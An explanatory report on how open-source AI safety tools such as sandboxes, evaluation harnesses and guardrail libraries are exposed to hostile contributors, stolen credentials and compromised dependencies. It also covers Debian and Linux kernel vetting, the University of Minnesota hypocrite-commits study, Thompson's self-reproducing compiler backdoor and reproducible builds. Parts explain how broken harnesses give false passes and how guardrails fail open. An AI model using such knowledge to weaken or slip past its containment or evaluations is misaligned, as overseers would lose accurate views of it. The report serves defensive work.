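# Trusting contributors to open-source AI safety tools

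## What open AI safety tools do, and what it means to trust a contributor

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and propose changes to. Much of the software for testing and containing AI models is open source, including tools that government institutes and the largest AI companies depend on. Three kinds affect safety most directly. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the code or AI agent inside it can reach. An evaluation harness runs tests on an AI model and scores the results. A guardrail library checks or filters what goes into and comes out of a model. Strangers can propose changes to all of these, and accepted changes will run on the machines of people who know nothing about who wrote them.

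### The tools and who relies on them

AI agents write programs and run them, often before any person has read the code. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* explains that such code is isolated because, on a shared group of machines, it could reach other applications or the machine underneath. gVisor, an open-source sandbox that Google developed, provides this isolation. A program normally gets files, memory and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. gVisor intercepts the program's requests and handles them in a separate kernel, so the program never touches the machine's own kernel directly, according to *Agent Sandbox*, Kubernetes' documentation for a tool that runs isolated workloads. Google runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. gVisor's website also lists Anthropic, which uses it to contain code execution in claude.ai and regularly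 contributes code to the project, and OpenAI, which uses it for "some higher-risk tasks".

The best-known open harness in AI safety is probably Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, released in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset of questions or tasks, "solvers" that give them to the model and collect its output, and "scorers" that grade the output. The introductory example in UK AISI's *Inspect* tests whether a model can tell where a person will look for a sweater that someone else has moved, and it uses a model to grade the answers. Apollo Research, which tests AI agents, dropped its in-house framework after trying Inspect for three months. METR, another evaluator, built its own platform on Inspect. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to the code, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. A companion project,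 Inspect Evals, collects over 200 ready-made tests.

NeMo Guardrails, from the chip company NVIDIA, sits between a model and its users. NVIDIA describes it as a Python package that can block, alter or validate messages in either direction. Each check is called a "rail". One rail may mask phone numbers, and another may stop a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safety rules. The software company Red Hat includes the package in OpenShift AI, its platform for running models, according to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*. Some users therefore get NeMo Guardrails as part of a larger product.

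### The path of a change

A contributor is anyone who offers a change to a project, whether or not they have the right to accept it. Someone with no connection to Inspect who fixes a bug in one of its scorers and submits the fix is a contributor. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which outside contributors can read the project's code but cannot change it. They edit a copy and send a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer may accept or refuse. At this stage the project places only a little trust in the contributor. A maintainer spends time reading the proposal, and many projects run automatic tests on new code before anyone has looked at it.

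A maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes into a project or to publish its releases. When a maintainer reviews a change, everyone downstream trusts them to be honest, competent and attentive. Competence and attention are harder to secure than honesty. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for protecting software on its way from author to user. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), extended it to the writing and reviewing of source code. But a working draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* offers no remedy for a harmful change that looks harmless to the reviewer, or for a reviewer who approves a change without reading it.

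If the maintainer is satisfied, the change is merged into the official source. Careful projects require two people to approve a change before it is merged. They rely on the two accounts belonging to different people, since one person could use a sock puppet (a false account posing as an independent person) to approve their own work. They also rely on the hosting service to enforce the rule and to record truthfully who did what.

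The merged source next goes to the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and often publishes a project's code. The pipeline downloads the project's dependencies, which are the outside software needed to build or run it, and produces a package. Users of the package trust whoever operates the pipeline to add nothing to what the maintainers reviewed. They also trust the authors of every dependency, few of whom will have heard of Inspect.

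A maintainer, or a pipeline using a maintainer's credentials, then releases the package to a public registry. Inspect and NeMo Guardrails are released on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Users trust the holders of those credentials to upload a package that matches the public source. They can check this only if the project supplies evidence such as a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build pipeline produced the package.

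One command installs a tool, its dependencies, and their dependencies. These can include dozens or hundreds of packages, and Ladisa and colleagues conclude that no user can review them all properly, so users have to trust the community to notice trouble in time. A user can pin a dependency to an exact version or commit (a single recorded change) so that it cannot change unnoticed. Pinning keeps out bad releases published later, but it doesn't fix flaws already in the pinned version. It delays repairs as well as attacks, so somebody still has to decide when to move to a newer version.

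Ordinary changes follow this whole route. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) describes how the company contributed a rail to NeMo Guardrails 0.23 that passes a user's message to a trained classifier, then shipped the feature to its own customers in OpenShift AI 3.5. Red Hat is a known partner of NVIDIA, but customers who turn on that rail are relying on reviewers at both companies, probably without having thought about them.

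### Four ways in

A supply-chain attack targets software's users through the code, people or systems that produce it. SLSA sorts these attacks by stage, from the producer to the moment of use. Sorting them by whose authority the attacker exploits is more useful for deciding whom to trust.

A hostile contributor has no authority and must get a bad change past a reviewer. Ladisa and colleagues assume an attacker who starts from this position and can use public information, contact maintainers, send them changes, and open any number of fake accounts. Their taxonomy lists 107 ways to attack from there and deliberately excludes insiders.

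The second way in is through those insiders, since a maintainer who turns hostile already has the right to change the code. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the repository added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. SLSA notes that review by a second person could have caught it. Such review works against one bad insider among honest colleagues, but SLSA has no control for a project whose leadership is itself malicious. Users can look for an active community that might spot bad code, or for an organization with a reputation to lose, and the draft calls the decision "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

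An attacker with stolen credentials acts under an honest person's name. Codecov, a company whose tool measures how thoroughly tests cover a program, was attacked this way when someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to the storage from which users downloaded the tool. The attacker opened no pull request, so there was nothing to review. Judging a contributor's character does not help either. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for scoring the reputation of open-source contributors, excludes hijacked accounts from what such scores can catch, because the attacker inherits the good record that the account's owner earned.

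The last of the four ways in is a compromised dependency, where the attacker never touches the target project. In the event-stream case, named after a JavaScript package, the attacker controlled an innocuous-looking dependency and published a malicious version of it with no matching change in its source code. Every dependency has its own contributors, maintainers, credentials and dependencies, so an attacker can use any of the other ways in against it, out of sight of the target project's maintainers.

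This division is approximate. The person or group behind the 2024 xz-utils backdoor began as a contributor and later became a maintainer. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into the company's build platform. That attack fits the division only if a project's build platform counts as one of its dependencies, which seems reasonable because the project needs the platform and someone has to keep it secure.

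### When the compromised software is a safety tool

Malicious code in any package can steal data or damage a machine. In a safety tool, it can also leave people with a false belief about an AI model, and they may act on that belief for months.

A harness usually still prints a score when an evaluation is broken, and honest mistakes have already produced some badly wrong scores. In τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline section, according to earlier work cited in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). Faulty checks can also make scores too low, and in the Chrome tasks of OSWorld, a test of computer use, they understated performance by 28%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten open benchmarks for agents and found implementation flaws in more than half. Eight of the ten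 came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. Inspect has had errors too. In late 2026, UK AISI's change log recorded a fix for blank answer choices, which had shifted the letters of a multiple-choice question.

Nothing suggests that anyone planted these flaws. They matter here because a false pass shows no sign of an attack or of any other problem. In a 2025 funding appeal on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, the maintainers of Inspect Evals reported that users had run into silent failures, and that a changed dependency could make a test "start working differently, without being noticed". They said the evaluations were used for high-stakes work such as testing models before release. The users doing this work, including UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, ran their own quality checks. These checks offer some protection, although the maintainers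 considered them wasted and duplicated effort.

For a sandbox, the consequence is a weaker barrier than the testers think they have. When UK AISI published *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, its main worry was that an agent would damage infrastructure by accident, but the institute also runs tests in which the agent is supposed to try to escape, and the safety of those tests depends on the barrier. Inspect, the test harness, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. This keeps the model away from the harness, but it also means the sandbox doesn't contain the harness's code, which runs with whatever access the researcher's machine allows.

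A guardrail library can stop filtering while the application keeps running as usual. A filter "fails closed" if it blocks everything when its check cannot run, and "fails open" if it lets everything through. According to NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, what NeMo Guardrails does depends on the engine, the rail and the outside service involved, and developers who write their own checks must define the behavior themselves. A filter that has failed open produces no refusals, but neither does a working filter that receives only harmless requests, so an operator may learn of the failure only by testing for it. NVIDIA recommends such tests, and also recommends versioning the library, its configuration, the prompts and any external models together.

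Evaluation machines are also worth breaking into for the keys and logs they hold. Inspect reads the access keys for commercial models from the machine's environment and, by default, writes its logs to a folder on the same machine. A thief can use a stolen key to run models at the owner's expense. If the evaluator is testing a model before its release, the key may give the thief access to that model, and the logs may show what it can do.

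### The bootstrapping problem

Trust bootstrapping is how a project comes to trust a contributor or a piece of software it has no history with. People usually earn this trust through a track record. Ladisa and colleagues describe how accounts, including anonymous ones, gain trust through steady work of good quality until the project makes their owners maintainers. A newcomer can build a track record only if somebody accepts their first few changes without one.

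A contributor can also build a track record in bad faith. The attacker in the xz-utils case made significant contributions that looked legitimate, and most of them are still in the code (*Beneath the Mask*, 2025). *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counted only eight commits with malicious content. Good work shows that a person is capable, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do once they have the right to publish.

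One approach is to judge the code instead of the person. SLSA includes "Trust code, not individuals" among its guiding principles, on the grounds that code is static and can be analyzed, while people make mistakes, lose passwords and occasionally turn malicious. Practitioners partly agree. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) summarizes an industry meeting where one participant treated every commit as possibly malicious, whoever sent it, and others held the same view. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) covers a later meeting for government staff, where participants placed their trust in open-source software in the code and the process that delivered it, but still wanted to know who had been involved. This seems realistic about the limits of review. If a skilled author can slip a bad change past a careful reviewer, the author's identity remains useful information, even to someone who would prefer to rely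 on the code alone.

These projects would lose much of their value if they refused all newcomers, though doing so would be simpler. When Inspect Evals launched in 2024, JJ Allaire, the creator of Inspect, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organizations had each been writing their own versions of the same tests, which meant duplicated work and little peer review. Heavy users are often best placed to improve a tool. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* announced both the decision to switch and plans to contribute features.

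The middle course is to admit newcomers but check their work more closely. For contributors with little history, *ARMS* recommends requiring smaller changes, passing tests and a maintainer's review instead of rejecting them. These checks take reviewers' time, and safety projects have little to spare. In its 2025 appeal, the Inspect Evals team calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most pull requests and bug reports on schedule, and expected to have fewer than 45. Donors on Manifund covered the $50,000 it asked for, which was meant to last until the end of November.

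## Vouching for people: Debian and the Linux kernel

Volunteer projects had to ration their reviewers' time long before evaluation harnesses existed. Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from other people's programs. Its members examine newcomers over several months and then give them broad rights. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of Debian and many other systems, consider changes from almost anyone but pass them up through a chain of maintainers. In both projects, trusted people vouch for those who aren't yet trusted, and everyone else checks cryptographic signatures to recognize who has been vouched for.

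### From newcomer to Debian Developer

A newcomer has no rights over Debian's archive, the store from which users install packages, and needs a sponsor to get a package into it. Debian describes a sponsor as an existing member who checks the newcomer's package, helps to fix its problems and uploads it once satisfied. Debian then records the newcomer as the package's maintainer. (In Debian's usage a maintainer is whoever looks after a package, including people who cannot yet publish it.)

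After some sponsored uploads, a contributor can apply to become a Debian Maintainer. Maintainers can upload a package without a sponsor once a full developer has given them permission for it. A mistake or betrayal at this stage affects only the users of those packages.

Full members are called Debian Developers. An uploading developer can upload any package in the archive, log in to most of the machines that keep Debian running, vote on the project's affairs and read its private mailing list. Debian expects applicants for uploading status to have maintained packages for at least six months, through sponsors, in a team or as a Debian Maintainer. Translators, writers and others can become non-uploading developers, who can vote but have only the upload rights of a Debian Maintainer. They need a visible and significant record of work, but Debian sets no fixed period for it.

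The applicant also needs an OpenPGP key, which has two halves. The owner keeps the private half secret and signs files with it, and anyone can check those signatures with the public half. Since anybody can make a key in any name, Debian wants existing members to confirm whose it is by signing it. Debian's *Applicant's Checklist* sets the minimum for a developer at two signatures from official developers and encourages more from other well-connected people. The Debian Wiki's list of requirements, last confirmed in April 2020, required only one signature for a prospective Debian Maintainer. The key also had to be an RSA key (a long-established type) of at least 4,096 bits that Debian could link to a real-world identity.

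Applicants collect these signatures by meeting people. They can go to a key-signing party, where developers compare identity documents and keys, or look for a nearby member in Debian's list of people willing to sign. According to the wiki, applicants who have waited several weeks without an answer should email Debian's members with their exact location and some big cities nearby, so that someone can search the developer database. If no developer is within reach, Debian's *Step 1* allows an applicant to send a scanned passport or driver's license, signed with their key.

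An advocate must then support the application. Debian's guide for applicants, *Applying to Become a Member*, reserves this role for a developer who has worked with the applicant over the past months and believes they can contribute successfully. Volunteers at the front desk look at what the applicant has done and assign an application manager when one is free. The manager runs a four-part check that includes the identity check. Applicants must also have read Debian's Social Contract and free software guidelines and agree to follow them. Debian's reference manual for developers describes the aim as verifying "your identity and intentions, and checking your technical skills".

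The manager gathers the evidence, but the Debian Account Managers decide whether to approve the applicant. If they do, the applicant's public key goes into the Debian keyring, the collection of keys that the archive checks every upload against. The new developer can then publish an update to an existing package without anyone else reading it.

This gives Debian good evidence of skill, since sponsors have seen months of the applicant's packages. The long wait also helps to pick out people who will stay, which is why Debian treats the whole process as part of its quality assurance. Intentions are harder to check, because an applicant who plans to betray the project can agree to the Social Contract as easily as anyone else, and an attacker with a salary can spend six months doing good packaging work.

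### The kernel's chain of maintainers

Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel without joining an organization. The contributor emails a patch, a text listing the lines to add and remove, to a public mailing list and to the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel. Reviewers reply on the list. The contributor may have to send several versions before a maintainer accepts the patch, and many patches are never accepted.

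Each patch must carry a sign-off, a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives a name and an email address. By adding it, the contributor agrees to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, certifying that they wrote the change, built it on earlier work under a suitable license, or received it from someone who certified the same. They also accept that the record of their contribution is public and permanent. The sign-off is a legal statement about where the code came from and does not guarantee that the code works or is safe. It involves no cryptography, so a contributor can type any name. Maintainers who accept a patch add their own sign-offs below, and the list shows who handled the change.

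Each kernel subsystem, such as networking or a family of drivers, has its own maintainers. They collect accepted patches in their own repositories and ask the next person up to take them, in a chain that ends with Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. These requests are also called pull requests, but unlike those a stranger sends to Inspect, they come from a maintainer the recipient usually knows and contain work that somebody has already reviewed. The maintainer signs a tag, a label fixed to one exact state of the repository, with a PGP key, the same kind of key Debian uses. According to the Linux Kernel Archives' *Nitrokey digital tokens for kernel developers*, anyone whose copy carries a matching signature can be sure that nobody has added or removed code, whichever server the copy came from.

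Torvalds could not check every line himself, so the kernel depends heavily on the judgment of the people one step below him, and on how well they judge the people below them. First-time contributors need very little trust because maintainers decide on each patch separately. Maintainers need much more trust, and the kernel community took trouble to verify their keys in particular.

### The 2011 break-in and the web of trust

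The kernel's official repositories are on kernel.org. In 2011 intruders compromised the site's core systems, so users could no longer rely on the server to identify genuine code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* explains that the administrators have since assumed that any part of their infrastructure could be compromised at any time. They trust the developers and never the servers, however well they protect them.

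If the servers can't be trusted, developers have to sign their work on their own machines, and recipients have to check the signatures. To do that, recipients need to know which key belongs to which developer, and they can't safely get this information from the same servers. The kernel developers solved this with a web of trust, a network in which people sign one another's keys to confirm who owns them. A newcomer needs signatures from two other kernel developers, according to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, an account by LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's group for identity technology. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who directs IT for the foundation's projects, keeps the collected keys in a repository.

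The administrators also kept working on the servers. In August 2014, nearly three years after the break-in, they introduced two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the developer's usual login key (Kerner, 2014, *Linux Kernel Development Gets Two-Factor Authentication*). Moving trust onto developers makes their own computers a target. The PGP guide acknowledges this and says it was written partly to avoid merely shifting the blame for future incidents.

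Suppose Alice receives a signed pull request from Dana, whom she has never met. Alice once met Bruno, checked his passport and signed his key. Bruno later did the same for Dana.

1. Alice checks the signature on the request against Dana's public key. If it matches, the request came from someone who holds the private half of that key. So far she has no evidence that this person is Dana.
2. She finds Bruno's signature on Dana's key. Bruno signed the key together with Dana's name and email address, after she had shown him her passport and they had compared the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from it.
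3. She checks Bruno's signature against Bruno's public key. She knows this key is his because she verified it when they met.

If Bruno was careful, Alice can now conclude that the request came from the person he met as Dana. She can't calculate whether he was careful, which is a good reason to want signatures from two people who checked separately.

Alice would learn nothing more about Dana's work from additional signatures. Bruno confirmed Dana's name and may never have read her code. He also had no way to know her plans, and he would have signed for an attacker with a genuine passport. If someone steals Dana's private key, Alice's check of the chain will still succeed until Dana revokes the key and Alice learns of it. The chain does protect Alice against someone who breaks into a server and poses as Dana, which is the danger kernel developers had in mind after 2011. To judge Dana's skill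 and intentions, Alice has to look at Dana's record and at the code.

Some specialists doubt that webs of trust see much use. In December 2025 the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything really used the "cobweb of trust". Another subscriber suggested Debian's keyring, while noting that many cryptography experts find key-signing parties ridiculous. Funk (2025), in *Re: Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel. Nobody in that exchange named a third project, although a great deal of other software depends on these two.

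### The "hypocrite commits" study

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the Linux kernel's reviewers, without telling them, by sending patches that looked like small fixes but would introduce a flaw. They called these patches "hypocrite commits". The fullest account is a May 5, 2021 report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers. Kangjie Lu, one of the researchers, confirmed its findings on behalf of the university team, with one small correction (Lu (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*).

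The researchers sent five patches from two Gmail accounts under the names James Bond and George Acosta. One was apparently an honest fix sent under the Bond name by mistake. By the time its reviewer got to it, kernel developers knew the name was false, and they ignored the patch. Another was meant to be harmful, but its author had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked, and the change was correct. A maintainer accepted it.

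That leaves three bad patches. Maintainers rejected one within hours, having seen almost the same change before. A reviewer spotted the error in another the day it arrived and explained how to fix it, apparently taking the sender for a beginner. The sender never sent a corrected version. The driver's maintainer took six days to respond to the third, but also found it incorrect and suggested changes.

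The board concluded that the kernel's review had worked as intended, which is a little generous. Maintainers rejected all three buggy patches, but not always because of the planted bug, according to an LWN account reproduced in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Even if they had caught the bug every time, three patches would be too few to prove much. Lu, one of the researchers, was not quite accurate either in writing that reviewers had stopped all four of the study's patches, because the board had traced the correct one into the kernel's repository.

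The paper became public in November 2020, and the university's developers then sent nothing for months. On April 6, 2021, they submitted new patches of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, suspected another experiment. On April 20 he asked the community to reject everything from the university, and the next day he began to undo its earlier work. On April 22 the advisory board said the new patches seemed to be in good faith. Lu agreed in a statement, but conceded that they were superfluous and poor. Replying to the board's report, a kernel developer objected that there had been no deception in 2021 and that the community had still kept spreading inaccurate information about it. The ban covered everyone at the university, including people who had no part in the research.

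More than 80 developers then helped to check 435 older commits, most of them from the group's earlier bug-fixing research, and the board published what they found:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| In code that no longer mattered | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

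This review is better evidence about the kernel's defenses than the experiment that prompted it. More than 60 of these commits, about one in seven, were wrong when maintainers accepted them, and almost all seem to have been honest mistakes. If reviewers miss that many accidental errors, they would presumably miss some deliberate ones too, especially from someone who had studied what they tend to overlook. The error rate may be different for other contributors, since much of this work came from experimental bug-finding tools. An incorrect fix also doesn't necessarily create a security hole. Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University* reported that by late May Kroah-Hartman had sent Torvalds reversals of 37 patches, along with correct replacements.

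Outside researchers had complained about the ethics of the study months before the ban. *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a December 2020 letter to the chairs of the conference that had accepted the paper, objected that the study was an experiment on human subjects, namely the developers. The university's ethics committee appears to have granted an exemption only that month, long after the patches went out. The advisory board found the wasted effort especially hurtful. Reviewers' time is the kernel's scarcest resource, and an educational institution had let them spend it trying to teach a student who didn't exist.

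Readers argued about this under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One of the four people behind the original complaint wrote that wasted time counts as harm, and that academics who deceive their subjects need either consent or close independent oversight. Another reader thought the comparison with medical experiments was absurd. He pointed out that companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, and that a real attacker would not have published a paper afterwards. Someone replied that a senior person at the company authorizes those emails. This distinction seems right to me, and it suggests that for such a test to be fair, a few of the project's leaders should know about it and be able to stop it, while the reviewers stay unaware.

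The researchers had issued a public clarification in December 2020, and after the ban they published an open letter, quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*. They apologized but wrote that they had meant to improve Linux's security and would never intentionally harm it. Kroah-Hartman did not accept the letter. The Linux Foundation had already asked for full disclosure of the patches and withdrawal of the paper, and the researchers soon complied. In their letter to the conference, Wu and Lu (2021) gave two reasons for withdrawing. They said they should have first asked the community's leaders to approve their goals and methods, and they did not want their study to become a model for others.

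Relations then improved. The University of Minnesota promised better ethical training for staff and students in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, Cook (2021) thanked the group, on behalf of the wider community, for its earlier bug fixes. The board's recommendations included an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers who work with the kernel.

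### Known identities and pseudonyms

The kernel developers asked for the removal of the one study patch that was correct. The board explained that the community does not accept contributions it knows to be anonymous, and this one carried a false name. Removing sound code makes little sense under SLSA's principle of trusting code instead of individuals, but it makes more sense if a reliable record of who wrote what is valuable in itself.

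The review of the 435 commits is a good argument for such a record. Volunteers could find the group's work because its members had mostly used their own names and university addresses, though they needed extra searches for members who had used other accounts. If the researchers had sent every patch under a new pseudonym, volunteers would have had no known name or address to search for. Identity checks also make it harder for one person to act as both author and reviewer, and they give contributors something to lose, which may be why the researchers hid their names for this study but not for their honest work.

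But the requirement for a known identity didn't keep the false accounts out, because nobody verifies the name on an emailed patch. The researchers would have passed stricter checks too, since they were real academics with hundreds of accepted fixes. Such checks would also do little to stop an attacker who gets convincing documents from a government. Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026), in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, mention the "North Korean developer" problem, in which workers for that country get jobs or contributor roles under false identities. They describe it as a plague on companies as well as open-source projects. Companies usually ask for identity documents before they pay anyone, so volunteers at a conference are unlikely to do better.

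Checks also burden honest people. Key signing is easy for a developer who lives in a city with other developers or whose employer pays for conferences. It is much harder for someone who can't get a visa, can't afford to travel or can't leave a sick relative. Debian's alternatives help, but they require applicants to tell strangers where they live or send them a copy of a passport. The public record of signatures also carries risks, especially for a contributor who is avoiding a stalker or whose government dislikes their work on encryption. LF Decentralized Trust points out that a web of trust is useful only if outsiders can see who signed whose key, and that people often have reasons to keep such relationships private.

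Both projects leave some room for contributors who don't want to publish their real names. Debian accepts pseudonyms or anonymity "in certain circumstances", according to its wiki. The kernel's maintainers have made exceptions for individual contributors whose real identities some of them knew. The public then sees a pseudonym, while a few insiders know whom to contact if something goes wrong. Everyone else has to trust that those insiders checked properly and will keep the secret.

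The case for identity checks seems strong for people who can publish software but weak for people who can only propose changes. A maintainer will read a stranger's patch anyway, and a passport adds little to what the code shows. But an impostor or sock puppet who can release software without a second reviewer can do damage before anyone looks. Debian and the kernel already work roughly this way. Kernel maintainers don't ask for proof of identity with an emailed patch, while Debian requires one signature for a Debian Maintainer and two for a developer. For a project such as Inspect, verifying the few people who can merge or publish would take little work, while verifying all 240 or more contributors would take a lot and would probably drive some of them away.

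### Replacing the kernel's web of trust

In 2024, someone who had earned a maintainer's rights under an invented identity put a backdoor in xz-utils. This gave the Linux Foundation a reason to reconsider the existing web of trust. In October 2024 its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked for a way for developers to prove that they are real people with real relationships, without a central identity database. LF Decentralized Trust complained that the existing web exposes relationships and depends on manual work that is hard to justify for the foundation's hundreds of other projects.

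Under the proposed system, two developers who know each other sign statements confirming it, called verifiable relationship credentials, and their software exchanges these over a private channel. Each developer keeps a permanent identifier even when they change keys. A community such as the kernel can also issue membership credentials, and if it gives each person only one, a member can use it to prove that they are a distinct human being. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, would keep the rest of their identity private. A kernel developer could show the credential to another project where they have no record, which might give that project some evidence about them.

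*The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*, from Affinidi, the company building much of the software, adds that employers and governments could also issue credentials, and that a maintainer who had vouched for someone could later withdraw the credential. Being able to withdraw it would improve on a signature that stays on a key for years after the two people have lost touch. Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, said of supply-chain attacks that "it doesn't completely erase it, it just raises the cost."

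Gore's estimate sounds about right. Separate credentials from several issuers would be harder to fake than one friendly maintainer's signature. But an attacker could be a real person with real colleagues, and the credentials would show no more about that person's plans than Bruno's signature shows about Dana's. They also wouldn't show who writes the code. A verified human could have an AI agent write every patch, and under the proposal the software that manages someone's credentials may also be an AI agent.

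The system's developers have tested it mainly at their own events. At a summit in February 2026, about 200 people tried an app that issued the credentials. LF Decentralized Trust counted over 650 new connections between people, but Affinidi counted 251 connections and 148 relationship credentials. The trial showed that newcomers could use the app, but it did not test whether the credentials would stop an impostor. Kernel maintainers saw the tools at a workshop the same week. The Applied Social Media Lab, the Harvard group that helped to draft the credentials, reported in *ASML presents at the Linux Foundation Summit Week* (2026) that maintainers recognized the promise of the approach. The reaction on the kernel developers' own social network was cooler. When Leemhuis, a kernel developer, posted extracts from the plan there, someone asked whether it was just the PGP web of trust, "a 30 year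 old thing".

Accounts of the project's progress differ. The program for LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026) described the credentials as "being implemented" to replace the kernel's web of trust, while Affinidi wrote that the system was still being explored. A version for the kernel was due to be ready for maintainers to review in Prague on October 8, 2026. Reed and colleagues were scheduled to demonstrate the software at a developers' conference there the day before and argue that kernel.org could adopt it. By early December, neither the foundation nor the maintainers appeared to have announced a decision, and the kernel was apparently still using its PGP web of trust.

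## Reproducible builds and signed provenance: checking the package instead of the person

A kernel maintainer who checks a signature learns who sent the code, but nothing about the program users will run, because most users install a package that somebody else has built. Building the package may involve compiling the source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that hardly anyone can read. An attacker who can tamper with that step doesn't need to get anything past the reviewers, who only read the source. Several techniques let outsiders check the step without knowing any of the people involved.

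### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson's Turing Award lecture, describes the most worrying version of this problem. Thompson had modified a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added an extra password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second modification that made the compiler insert both modifications whenever it compiled its own source. He could then compile the modified source once, install the result as the official compiler and restore the clean source. Every later compiler built from the clean source would still have both modifications.

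This is possible because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the previous version to compile it. Thompson also gave a harmless example, in which a programmer adds a new symbol for the vertical tab. The programmer first writes the character's numeric code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler can translate the symbol, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. Each later compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it, even though the number is no longer in the source.

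According to Wheeler (2010) in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson used the attack against another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. The malicious compiler never left the company. Karger and Schell had already described a self-preserving trap door of this kind in a 1974 security evaluation for the US Air Force. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code, and his lecture's subtitle suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

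### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler showed that outsiders can detect Thompson's attack by using a second compiler, an idea Henry Spencer had posted briefly in 1998. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a formal proof and reports tests of the method on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC.

Suppose a user has a compiler binary A, its supposed source code S, and an unrelated compiler T. Let c(S, X) be the binary produced by compiling S with compiler X.

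1. The user compiles S with A. The result, c(S, A), should be identical to A. This shows only that the build is repeatable, since Thompson's compiler would also pass.
2. The user compiles S with T, which gives a new compiler, B = c(S, T). T translates code in its own way, so B's instructions will differ from A's, but B should behave as S prescribes.
3. The user compiles S again, this time with B, which gives c(S, B).
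4. The user compares c(S, B) with A, bit by bit.

If A is an honest translation of S, then A and B are the same program in different machine code. They must produce the same output from the same input, so c(S, B) = c(S, A) = A. If A contains a hidden modification, it has had no chance to copy itself into c(S, B), because the user never ran A in steps 2 and 3. The comparison then fails. (If an older compiler produced A, the user compiles that compiler's source in step 2 instead.)

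The main assumption is that T contains no malicious code that affects the result of this test. Wheeler calls T "trusted", but it may contain other malicious code. A compiler from an unrelated project is a good choice for T. So is one much older than A, because its developers could hardly have targeted a compiler that didn't exist yet. The same assumption covers the computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files. T must also interpret the language of S correctly, and the compiler that S describes must always give the same output for the same input.

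Wheeler expected few people to do this themselves and suggested that organizations could run the test and publish the results. Users would then be trusting people again, though they could choose whom and ask several. Each release would also need a new test. Otherwise an attacker could add a self-preserving modification to the source of one version and delete it from the source of the next, and someone who read only the later source would find nothing.

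### How a reproducible build works

Diverse double-compiling fails if the same source gives a slightly different binary each time, as happens with a lot of ordinary software. A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source in the same specified environment gets bit-for-bit identical output. To achieve this, developers have to hold constant or remove everything else that can affect the output.

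Developers first record which compiler, build tools and dependencies they used, with exact versions, so that others can install the same ones. Debian keeps this record in a "buildinfo" file for each package. Developers then remove accidental differences between builds. Many tools write the current time into their output, so two untampered builds of the same source a minute apart won't match. A common remedy is an environment variable, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives the tools a fixed time to use, often that of the last source change. Some tools also pack files in whatever order the disk returns them, which developers fix by sorting the list. Others record the path of the build folder. Levsen's slides, *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (2026), rank the common causes as timestamps, which are listed six times, then build paths, then "all the rest".

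If a build is reproducible, someone with no connection to the original builder can repeat it and compare hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice two different files never share one. If the hashes match, either the package is what the source produces or somebody has tampered with both builds in the same way. The second becomes less likely with each additional person who repeats the build on separate machines.

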